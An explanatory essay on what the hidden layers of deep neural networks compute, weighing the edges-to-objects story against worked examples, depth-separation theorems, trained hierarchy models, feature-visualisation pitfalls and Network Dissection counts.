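# Hidden layers in deep neural networks: the layer-by-layer story and what has been verified

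## Hidden layers and the claim that they build concepts step by step

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of simple arithmetic stages. The stages between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Their arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones.

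The word "hidden" is a little misleading, because anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and record every intermediate value it computes on any input. But we lack an account of what all those numbers do together. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that there was still little insight into how the image networks of their day worked inside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

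The usual layer-by-layer story is that early layers detect simple things such as edges, and later layers combine these into textures, then parts, then whole objects or ideas. Some networks fit parts of this story well. How much of it anyone has tested is a separate question that depends on what the layers actually compute.

### What a hidden layer computes

The basic element is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ:

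h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. A neuron's activation is its value h on a particular input. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and a network made only of such layers, each feeding the next, is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Even a small MLP with three inputs, hidden layers of four and five neurons, and one output has 47 parameters (weights and biases), by the formula in Ye (2026), *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*.

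Without the nonlinear function, each layer would compute only weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, so one layer could compute anything a hundred layers could.

Image networks mostly use a kind of layer that needs fewer weights, the convolution. A small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the image, and the same weights are used at every position. A 3×3 filter sliding over a 6×6 image produces a 4×4 grid of values, the feature map, with high values wherever the local patch matches the filter's pattern. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied starts with 96 filters, each covering 7×7 pixels in three colours, so its first layer has 14,112 weights, not counting biases. Many such networks also use pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. This shrinks the map and makes small shifts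 of the image matter less.

Because these operations are stacked, a unit in the fifth layer receives signals from a much larger patch of the image than a unit in the first. The wiring produces this widening even in an untrained network, although it is easy to mistake for a result of learning. It makes a hierarchy from small patterns to large objects possible, but does not show that training has produced one.

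Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer ℓ contains an attention module and an MLP block, and each of them adds its output to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

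hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several heads multiplies the stream by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. The head then takes dot products of the queries and keys, and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one for each query. The weights determine how much of each position's value goes into the update at the query's position. The MLP block handles each position separately. In the original design it computes W₂ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and a "neuron" in a transformer usually means one entry of the inner vector, ReLU(W₁h + b₁).

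Because every component only adds to the stream, the stream after any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention modules and MLP blocks have added so far. A later layer therefore doesn't have to build on the layer just before it. Layer 20 can use what layer 2 added, or the original token. This makes an assembly line a rather poor picture of a transformer, though it is a fair one of a plain stack of layers, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

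### Where the story comes from

Early visual evidence supported the story. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) reported that a network trained on unlabelled photographs learned edge detectors in its first layer, object parts in its second and objects in its third.

Lee and colleagues' network differed from most current ones in ways that bear on the result. They trained it one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting on the next, and its task was to model the statistics of images rather than to identify what was in them. The first layer failed to learn oriented edges when they removed a training term that kept most units inactive most of the time. For the second layer, trained on natural scenes, they drew each filter as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, so the pictures were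 bound to look as if they were assembled from edges. Object parts appeared when they trained the upper layers on images from a single category, such as faces or cars.

Lee and colleagues also took measurements, which are better evidence. They scored how well each feature on its own could distinguish faces, motorbikes and cars, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the network trained on faces, the average score rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For cars, the figures were 0.43, 0.72 and 0.87. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since the face network's upper layers were trained only on faces. But upper layers trained on a mixture of four categories showed the same trend on a different measure of selectivity, which is harder to explain that way. Adding the second layer's activations to the first's also raised a separate classifier's accuracy in sorting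 photographs into 101 categories from 60.5% to 65.4%, with 30 training images per class.

Zeiler and Fergus extended this account to a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. All its layers were trained together, as has since become standard. They visualised a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5 by projecting unit activations back onto pixels. The pictures showed corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures (such as mesh patterns) and text in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire objects (including keyboards and dogs in varied poses) in layer 5. They wrote that the pictures showed "the hierarchical nature of the features in the network". One of their examples fits this account less well, because a feature map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, responded to the grass in the background of its photographs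 and not to the varied objects in front.

Soon after, in 2015, the deep learning researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton set out the general form of this claim, according to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface from 2020. Plaat illustrates it with face recognition, where the first hidden layer may encode edges, the second simple structures of edges, the third noses or eyes, and the fourth a face. Plaat's "may" marks this as an illustration rather than a measured result.

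Textbooks still teach that hidden layers build concepts step by step. According to Ye, early layers of a convolutional network tend to capture edges and simple textures, deeper layers encode more abstract concepts such as object parts, and this organisation is a key reason why such networks perform well. The last point is a strong causal claim, but Ye covers the hierarchy in a single paragraph, without a proof or an experiment, while spending many pages proving that networks can approximate a broad class of functions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches the same lesson using a picture that Zeiler and Fergus made thirteen years earlier.

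### Four claims that can come apart

The layer-by-layer story combines at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

If individual units stood for concepts, one neuron might represent "dog face" and another "text". *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes the familiar progression from edges to motifs to task-specific representations, then states that no single neuron or filter typically corresponds to one human-meaningful concept. These two claims are compatible, because a network's representations could become more abstract with depth while each concept remained spread over many units.

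The claim that abstraction rises with depth is therefore a separate one, and researchers can test it without interpreting individual neurons. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) sorted images into high, middle and low groups by low-level properties such as edge density. It then checked, at each layer, whether an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar activations, came from the same group. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of them did. The share fell markedly in the later layers of two networks trained to classify images, which fits the layer-by-layer story. In iGPT, a transformer trained to predict pixels, it rose to 51% in the middle layers and then declined slightly. So abstraction does rise with depth in some networks, but this seems to depend on what the network was trained to do.

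The story also says that later features are built from earlier ones. In a plain stack this is trivially true in one sense, since the second layer's only input is the first layer's output. A more specific and interesting claim is that the dog-face unit gets its value from units for eyes and noses, through identifiable weights. Finding an edge detector in layer 1 and a dog-face detector in layer 4 does not establish this, because the dog-face unit might depend mostly on fur. Sharkey and colleagues mention research in which image models recognised elephants by their hide more than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them up. A unit that responds reliably to pictures of fish could therefore be getting its value from the fingers.

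The last claim is that the network's output depends on these features. A unit can have a clear meaning and still have little effect on the network's answer, as Zeiler and Fergus showed by covering different parts of photographs with a grey square and observing what changed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to human faces, but the answer depended on the dog.

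### Two networks with the same behaviour

You cannot tell what happens in a network's hidden layers from its behaviour alone, as a small example shows. Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum can compute it. For any function ax₁ + bx₂ + c, the outputs on (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as those on (0,1) and (1,0), namely a + b + 2c. For exclusive-or, the two totals are 0 and 2. A network of this kind therefore needs a hidden layer, and two neurons in that layer are enough. Here are two ways to do it.

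The sum network: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The difference network: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum network: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Sum network: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Sum network: output | Difference network: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Difference network: ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Difference network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
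| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These networks give identical outputs on the four inputs that define the task, but their hidden values are quite different. In the sum network, one neuron counts how many inputs are on, and the other becomes active only when both are. In the difference network, one neuron responds to the first input without the second, and the other responds to the second without the first. The hidden layers also keep different information. The sum network produces the same pair of hidden values for (0,1) and (1,0), so those values give the number of inputs that are on but not which one. The difference network distinguishes those two cases but produces the same hidden values for (0,0) and (1,1).

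Barez and colleagues make the corresponding point about large models. Two of them can match on every input and output tested while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. (Whether any amount of evidence singles out one explanation is a harder problem.)

### How much different kinds of evidence can support

The same two networks show what an investigator can and cannot conclude from each kind of evidence about a hidden layer.

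The weakest grade of evidence is that a unit looks meaningful. A label based only on when a neuron is active can be wrong, as the sum network shows. One of its neurons would be labeled "at least one input is on" and the other "both inputs are on", which seems sensible because exclusive-or means "at least one but not both". But the first neuron has the value 2 on (1,1). If it only detected whether at least one input was on, its value would be 1, and the network would output 1 − 2 = −1 instead of the correct 0.

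The next stronger grade of evidence comes from decoding information from a layer's activations, typically by training a small classifier on them. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, an investigator can decode which of the two inputs is on from the difference network's hidden layer, but the output is a plain sum of the two neurons, so it loses that distinction.

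Intervening on a neuron directly tests whether the network uses it. Setting the sum network's second neuron to zero changes the output on (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged, so the network uses the neuron only for that input. This doesn't establish what the neuron computes, because a neuron that multiplied the two inputs would have the same values on all four input pairs and give the same result. Barez and colleagues state that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing that one has identified the mechanism behind it.

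Deriving the computation from the weights also covers inputs that nobody has tried. With s = x₁ + x₂, the sum network outputs 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. The difference network computes the distance between the inputs, |x₁ − x₂|.

The last grade is a successful prediction about a new test. On the input (½, ½), the tent gives 1 and the distance gives 0. On (2, 0), the tent gives 0 and the distance gives 2. An investigator can write these numbers down before running the networks. With two hidden neurons, the predictions are unlikely to fail because the derivation covers the whole network. In a large network, a derivation covers some of the weights and approximates or ignores the rest, so investigators need a new test to find out whether the approximations and omissions mattered.

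These grades are only a rough ranking. An account can predict well even if no one has derived it from the network's weights, and a derivation can rely on an approximation that fails the first time someone tests it.

The field has not agreed on where on this scale a mechanism becomes "verified". Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and check the hypotheses. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, representational units and transformations that together produce a behaviour, but this definition gives no test for whether someone has found one. They also report that researchers use even basic terms such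 as "concept" and "feature" inconsistently, and often judge their methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible. Their survey proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims, which suggests that the field does not yet have one.

Here, a verified mechanism is a stated computation, tied to particular weights or components, that has correctly predicted the results of tests it was not fitted to. This is stricter than the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use. An engineer who can steer a model by adjusting a component, without knowing what it computes, has achieved a practical goal but has not verified a mechanism. The stated computation need not cover the whole network or be the only one that fits. The tent qualifies once the sum network has returned 1 on (½, ½). The label "at least one input is on" does not qualify, because it wrongly predicts an output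 of −1 on (1,1).

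## What mathematical theory proves about depth and hierarchy

The sum network in the exclusive-or example traces out a tent as the total of its inputs goes from 0 to 2. On an input x between 0 and 1, the same shape is the tent map:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) stacks copies of this map to prove that a deep network can be exponentially smaller than a shallow one that does the same job. Theorists call this kind of result a depth separation.

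### What depth makes possible

T has two linear pieces, one rising and one falling. Its output can be fed into a second copy of T. As x moves from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As x moves from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and the second copy produces another tent. Two copies therefore give four pieces, three give eight, and ten give 1,024. Each copy uses two hidden units, so the 1,024-piece sawtooth needs only 20.

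A network with one hidden layer cannot multiply pieces this way. Its output is a weighted sum of ReLU units, each of which bends at a single point, so n units give at most n + 1 pieces. It therefore needs at least 1,023 units to draw the same sawtooth. For thirty copies, the deep network uses 60 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs more than a billion.

Telgarsky showed that shallow networks can need far more nodes than deep ones even to approximate a function rather than match it exactly. His example uses 2ᵏ evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. For k = 43, a network with two nodes in each of 86 layers labels every point correctly, while every two-layer network with 524,288 nodes per layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the separation to networks with convolution and max-pooling.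 For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes computes a function that networks of at most k layers cannot approximate closely without exponentially many nodes.

These theorems show what networks can compute with suitable weights. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, they do not show that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact deep solution. Changing the weights can also destroy the sawtooth. If we halve the output weights of every copy, each tent peaks at ½ instead of 1. The output of one copy then stays within the rising half of the next, which passes it on unchanged, so ten copies draw the same single tent as one. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) raised the question of what happens when the wave changes slightly. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the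 sawtooth's depth advantage disappears if we measure a network's size by a norm, which depends on the magnitude of its weights, instead of by its number of neurons.

A network with ten hidden layers of two units each can compute a function with 1,024 linear pieces or one with only two, depending on its weights. Even the 1,024-piece sawtooth is a poor model of the layer-by-layer story, because every layer performs the same fold, so the tenth layer isn't more abstract than the first in any useful sense.

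Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved a separation in which the intermediate layer's role is easier to recognise. Their function has d inputs and depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, and the second applies a function of one variable to the sum. A network with one hidden layer cannot exceed a certain accuracy unless its width grows exponentially with d. (*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) sketches the proof.) The separation requires the function to change quickly with distance. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) proves that if the function's slope is at most 1, one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough for any fixed accuracy.

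### Functions built from functions of few variables

Telgarsky, Eldan and Shamir all chose functions that make depth pay. Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco (2015), in *I-theory on depth vs width*, argued that a much more natural family of functions benefits as well, an argument that Poggio later developed with Hrushikesh Mhaskar and others. These are functions composed of simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, such as:

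f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃( h₂₁( h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₂₂( h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

A shallow network that isn't built around this structure has to approximate f as a general function of eight variables. Under the bound that Poggio and colleagues use, approximating a function of d variables to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ units, or ten million for ε = 0.1 and d = 8. A deep network wired as the same tree only has to approximate seven functions of two variables, at about ten units each. These counts ignore constants and the way errors accumulate up the tree. Poggio and colleagues base their own comparison on VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a class of networks can fit however the examples are labeled. VC dimension bounds how much training data is needed, and it grows exponentially with d for the shallow network and quadratically for the deep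 one.

A wide enough shallow network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, so depth isn't strictly necessary here. The deep network needs fewer units because its wiring matches the structure of the function, and Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it prior information the shallow network lacks. They assume that the tasks we care about are compositional. For vision, they support this assumption with a theoretical argument about natural images, which contain several overlapping objects instead of one object on a plain background.

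Even if a function can be computed hierarchically, that doesn't determine what a network's hidden layers compute. For example, a network can compute whether an odd number of eight inputs are on by first pairing x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on, or by pairing x₁ with x₅, x₂ with x₆ and so on. Two networks could therefore both compute this function hierarchically and have no intermediate results in common.

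### Networks trained on an artificial hierarchy

None of the results described so far involve training. To find out what networks learn from hierarchical data, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) designed a family of artificial tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Its advantage is that the researchers know the hierarchy, because they defined it themselves.

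The model works like a small grammar. It replaces a class label with a string of s symbols, picked at random from the m strings the rules allow for that label. It then replaces each of those symbols with a string of s lower-level symbols, again picked from m alternatives, and continues for L levels. The network receives only the bottom string and the label. The m strings that can stand for the same symbol are synonyms, and no string can stand for two different symbols.

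In one of their set-ups, s is 2 and L is 3, so a label turns into two symbols, then four, then eight. With eight labels and m = 8, the grammar can produce 8⁸ strings, or about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn such tasks from roughly mᴸ examples per label, or 8 × 8³ = 4,096 in total here. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a significant fraction of all possible strings.

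They also measured what each layer had learned by swapping pieces of the input for synonyms and recording how far the layer's activations moved, relative to the typical distance between its activations on two unrelated inputs. A score of 0 means the swap doesn't change the layer's activations, and a score near 1 means it changes them as much as replacing the whole input. In a four-layer convolutional network trained on the three-level task, scores for lowest-level swaps fell towards 0 from the second layer on. Scores for swaps one level up did so from the third layer, and scores for top-level swaps did so in the fourth.

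The layer-by-layer story, put in this measurable form, holds for these networks. The measurement applies to whole layers, so it doesn't show whether any single unit stands for a symbol. Insensitivity at every level appeared at about the same training set size, so the layers didn't learn one after another, though the story might suggest they would.

Two variations show that the result depends on hidden features changing during training and on low-level strings correlating with the label. In the first, the researchers trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where the hidden features hardly change. These networks needed exponentially more data, even with an architecture matched to the grammar. The second variation changed the data. Under any given label, synonyms are normally as common as each other, while strings with different meanings mostly are not, and training uses this difference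 to group synonyms together. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version that kept the hierarchy but made every low-level string equally common under every label. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

To see whether photographs might have such a structure, Cagnetta and colleagues put plausible values for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into their formula. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. I would not put much weight on this match, because the range is wide and the inputs are guesses.

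### Proofs that training can find the hierarchy

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn a Random Hierarchy Model from about mᴸ examples, up to factors that grow more slowly, in a polynomial number of training steps. Before this, the formula for the number of examples rested on experiments and a heuristic argument. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples.

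Their proof relies on training the network one layer at a time from the bottom up, which is quite unlike the usual procedure but is how Lee and colleagues trained their image network in 2009. Each layer applies a fixed random nonlinear transformation, followed by a linear map trained to predict the final label from the first patch of symbols alone. Ren and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the patch length s and builds the network to match. The grammar must be unambiguous, every patch must occur often enough, and patches with different meanings must have detectably different label frequencies at every level. They prove that this last condition usually holds for randomly drawn rules, within a certain range of sizes.

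In this proof, each layer maps a patch to the probabilities of the possible labels given that patch. The layers do not recover the grammar's symbols, because inputs and labels alone do not, in general, reveal its exact rules. Synonyms have the same label probabilities, so the next layer can use these probabilities in place of the missing symbol. If an image network worked this way, an investigator looking for a nose detector would instead find the probabilities that the photograph showed each animal.

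*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that residual networks can learn a hierarchy of labels when trained layer by layer. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. Each example can have many labels, from simple ones like "curved line" to complex ones like "leaf". The theorem assumes that the simplest labels are easy functions of the input (the sign of a low-degree polynomial) and that every other label is an easy function of simpler labels. Under these assumptions, training learns all the labels with polynomial amounts of data and computation, without information about which label belongs to which level. The theorem covers much deeper hierarchies than earlier proofs did, including functions that only very deep circuits can compute efficiently.

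The result requires every training example to come with all its labels. A photograph of a car would need labels for its wheels, windows and curves as well as for the car, so the training data supplies the intermediate concepts that the layer-by-layer story expects a network to discover. Daniely calls this extremely strong supervision, and also lists the layer-by-layer training and a non-standard loss function as limitations. Daniely defends the assumption by arguing that people have in effect provided a vast number of such labels by creating the internet. Daniely leaves the question of whether real data is hierarchical in the required sense to future experiments.

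Layers don't correspond one-to-one with levels of the hierarchy in this proof either. After the network first gets a label right, several more layers have to sharpen the prediction before the next level can build on it, so one level can take up many layers.

### Abstraction can rise without composition

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied how abstraction changes with depth in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They call a concept abstract if a network represents it in the same way in different contexts. For example, to measure how abstract shape is in images of red and blue squares and circles, one subtracts the average activations for red circles from those for red squares, then does the same for the blue shapes. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between these two differences, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0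 if they are perpendicular.

Their main model is a linear network, which has no nonlinear function between its layers. Combining their two equations for depth gives the score of layer ℓ at the end of training, in a network with L hidden layers:

arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/(L+1)) · arctanh α(target)

On the arctanh scale, which stretches out values close to 1 and −1, the scores move in equal steps from the input to the training target. If the input scores 0.2 and the target 0.9, four hidden layers score 0.43, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.84. If the input and target scores are swapped, the hidden layers' scores fall from 0.84 to 0.43 through the same values. In this model, whether the score rises or falls depends on what the network has to predict, and depth has no built-in tendency to produce abstraction.

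A linear network's abstraction score can rise at every layer, even though the network cannot compute exclusive-or, let alone assemble a face from eyes and a nose. A measured rise in abstraction is therefore not evidence that later layers combine concepts from earlier ones.

The exact solutions require the strong assumptions that there are two concepts with symmetrical data, that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and that the layers share the work equally. For very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that passing activations through a ReLU never raises a positive score and generally lowers it. They have no comparable theory for deep nonlinear networks, but they tested some predictions in them. Deeper layers had higher scores in small convolutional networks trained on coloured shapes and in the image transformer DINOv3.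 In the language model Gemma 4, removing the nonlinear function from the MLP block just before the measured activations raised the score for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried.

### From a theorem to a particular network

Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that their findings explain why representations become more complex with depth in real applications, a pattern for which they cite Zeiler and Fergus. This follows only if the network in question solved its task using the hierarchy, and neither the experiments nor the proofs establish that it did.

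In the Random Hierarchy Model, the label depends on every symbol in the string, so a network cannot get nearly all the answers right by using only a small part of it. But if skin texture is enough to identify an elephant in a photograph, a network can reach high accuracy without representing the trunk or ears, however hierarchical the animal's structure is. The proofs also cover only layer-by-layer training, while most current networks train all their layers together. The theorems therefore don't apply to those networks, though the conclusion may still hold for them.

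The synonym test could supply the missing premise if researchers ran it on the trained network. For an image network, they could replace the eyes in a photograph of a face with other eyes, then compare how much each layer's activations change with how much they differ between unrelated photographs. If the network builds faces from parts, its activations should become insensitive to exchanged eyes at some middle layer, and to exchanged faces only at a later one. As a control, replacing the eyes with something that isn't an eye should still have a large effect at that middle layer. Otherwise, the layer may only have lost fine detail. Researchers should also check that an untrained network doesn't show the same pattern, because pooling alone makes later layers less sensitive to small changes. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest a similar test for language models, using exchanges of synonyms.

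In related measurements on photographs, networks that are less sensitive to smooth deformations of an image tend to perform better, as *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) notes. But stretching a nose slightly is a much weaker test than replacing it with a different nose. The stronger test requires a list of interchangeable parts. The Random Hierarchy Model provides one, but someone would have to write one for photographs, and a network that had built its hierarchy from other parts would still fail the test.

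## What units in image networks respond to, layer by layer

Most researchers who study image networks use a more direct method than the synonym test. They pick a unit and find out what activates it. Many of the pictures behind the layer-by-layer story come from this work, so it matters how researchers make them and what the pictures leave out.

### How researchers picture a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the few that activate it most. In a convolutional layer, researchers usually treat a filter and its whole feature map as one unit. If the nine strongest photographs all show dogs' faces, a viewer will probably label the unit "dog face". But those photographs also contain fur, collars and grass, so the viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the face or to one of these.

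Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards to see which pattern in a photograph drove a given activation. They kept that activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and passed the result back down towards the pixels. Where a pooling step had kept only the largest of several values, they returned the value to its original position, which they had recorded on the way up. They then replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's filters in transposed form, which spread each value back over the patch that had produced it. The final picture shows roughly which pattern drove the activation. It leaves out patterns that lowered the activation, and it applies only to that photograph.

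Feature visualisation creates an image from random noise instead of using photographs. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), the technique dates from 2009, and later researchers added constraints that make the pictures more appealing. Some of what a viewer sees therefore comes from these constraints rather than from the unit.

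All these methods show a unit at its most active. On most photographs its value is far lower, and the next layer uses those lower values too. Suppose a unit has the value 10 on dogs' faces and 3 on any patterned carpet. Every picture these methods produce for the unit would show a dog, but if carpets are much more common than dogs, most of the unit's total output will come from carpets. People can also introduce errors when they choose a unit's label and, in a publication, which units to print.

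### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualisations can be completely wrong. They gave a trained image network, Inception-V1, a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when visualised. A small classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy, and the new unit copies the network's feather unit when the input is a photograph and its doughnut unit when the input is synthetic. Repeating this for every unit in the last layer let them shuffle all of that layer's visualisations, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

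The same researchers got a similar result in another network, ResNet-50, without a classifier. Visualisations usually drive a unit to much higher values than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that become active only at those higher values. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Ordinary networks presumably don't contain such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered Inception-V1. They visualised its output units, whose meanings are known in advance, and fed the pictures back into the network. A good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate much the same hidden units as photographs of cats do. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those for photographs of different classes.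 The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but argue that it should match them in the layers that supposedly detect object parts.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method of this type. Even a perfect visualisation, which gives the images on which a unit is most and least active and its values there, isn't enough to predict the unit's value on a new image, or even whether that value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Another unit could have the same two extremes and behave quite differently in between. The dog-face pictures from a particular network may still be accurate, but the theorem means that they come with no guarantee and someone has to check them in another way. Geirhos and colleagues recommend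 using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a scoring rule in *Network Dissection*. They collected images in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and highlighted the regions above that level. They then compared the highlighted regions with the regions marked for each concept:

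IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the areas are totals over many images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that if the highlighted regions and the concept cover equal areas, they need to share only about 8% of each. It has to be fairly low because the highlighted regions are small by design, so even a unit highlighted only on sky would get a modest score if sky filled a much larger area. A "sky detector" in this sense may miss most of the sky or be active in many other places.

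Bau and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. One version was trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. To check the automatic labels for its units, they took descriptions that people had written for those units and asked other people whether each description fitted. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the project, breaks down the units with confirmed descriptions by type.

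| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All described units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

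The overall trend fits the layer-by-layer story. Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 described units in layer 1, but only 35 of 194 in layer 5. The order of parts and objects fits less well. Layer 2 has 22 object units and no part units, and in layer 3, where part units first appear, object units outnumber them 109 to 13. If the network assembled objects from parts that had their own units, part units should appear in earlier layers than object units.

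The boundaries between these types are blurry. People described one unit in layer 4 as responding to windows, while the automatic method matched it to a chequered texture. Some of the early "object" units may therefore be responding to textures. People also accepted fewer of the automatic labels in early layers, with 37% accepted in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports an order closer to the textbook one in VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional layers. The number of object parts with a matching unit peaked at 25 two layers before the end, where 28 kinds of object also had one. In the last convolutional layer, the number of parts fell slightly to 22, while the number of kinds of object nearly doubled to 51.

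The training task also affects what units detect. Zhou and colleagues found that versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example to add colour to grey photographs or to track things in video, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

### Whether the individual units are special

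Individual units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match a wider range of concepts than random mixtures of those units do. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by treating the layer's 256 units as the axes of a space and rotating those axes at random, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of the old units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer different detectors than the original, even though the rotation lost no information and the next layer could undo it exactly. If labels were equally easy to find in every direction, the two layers should have had about the same number.

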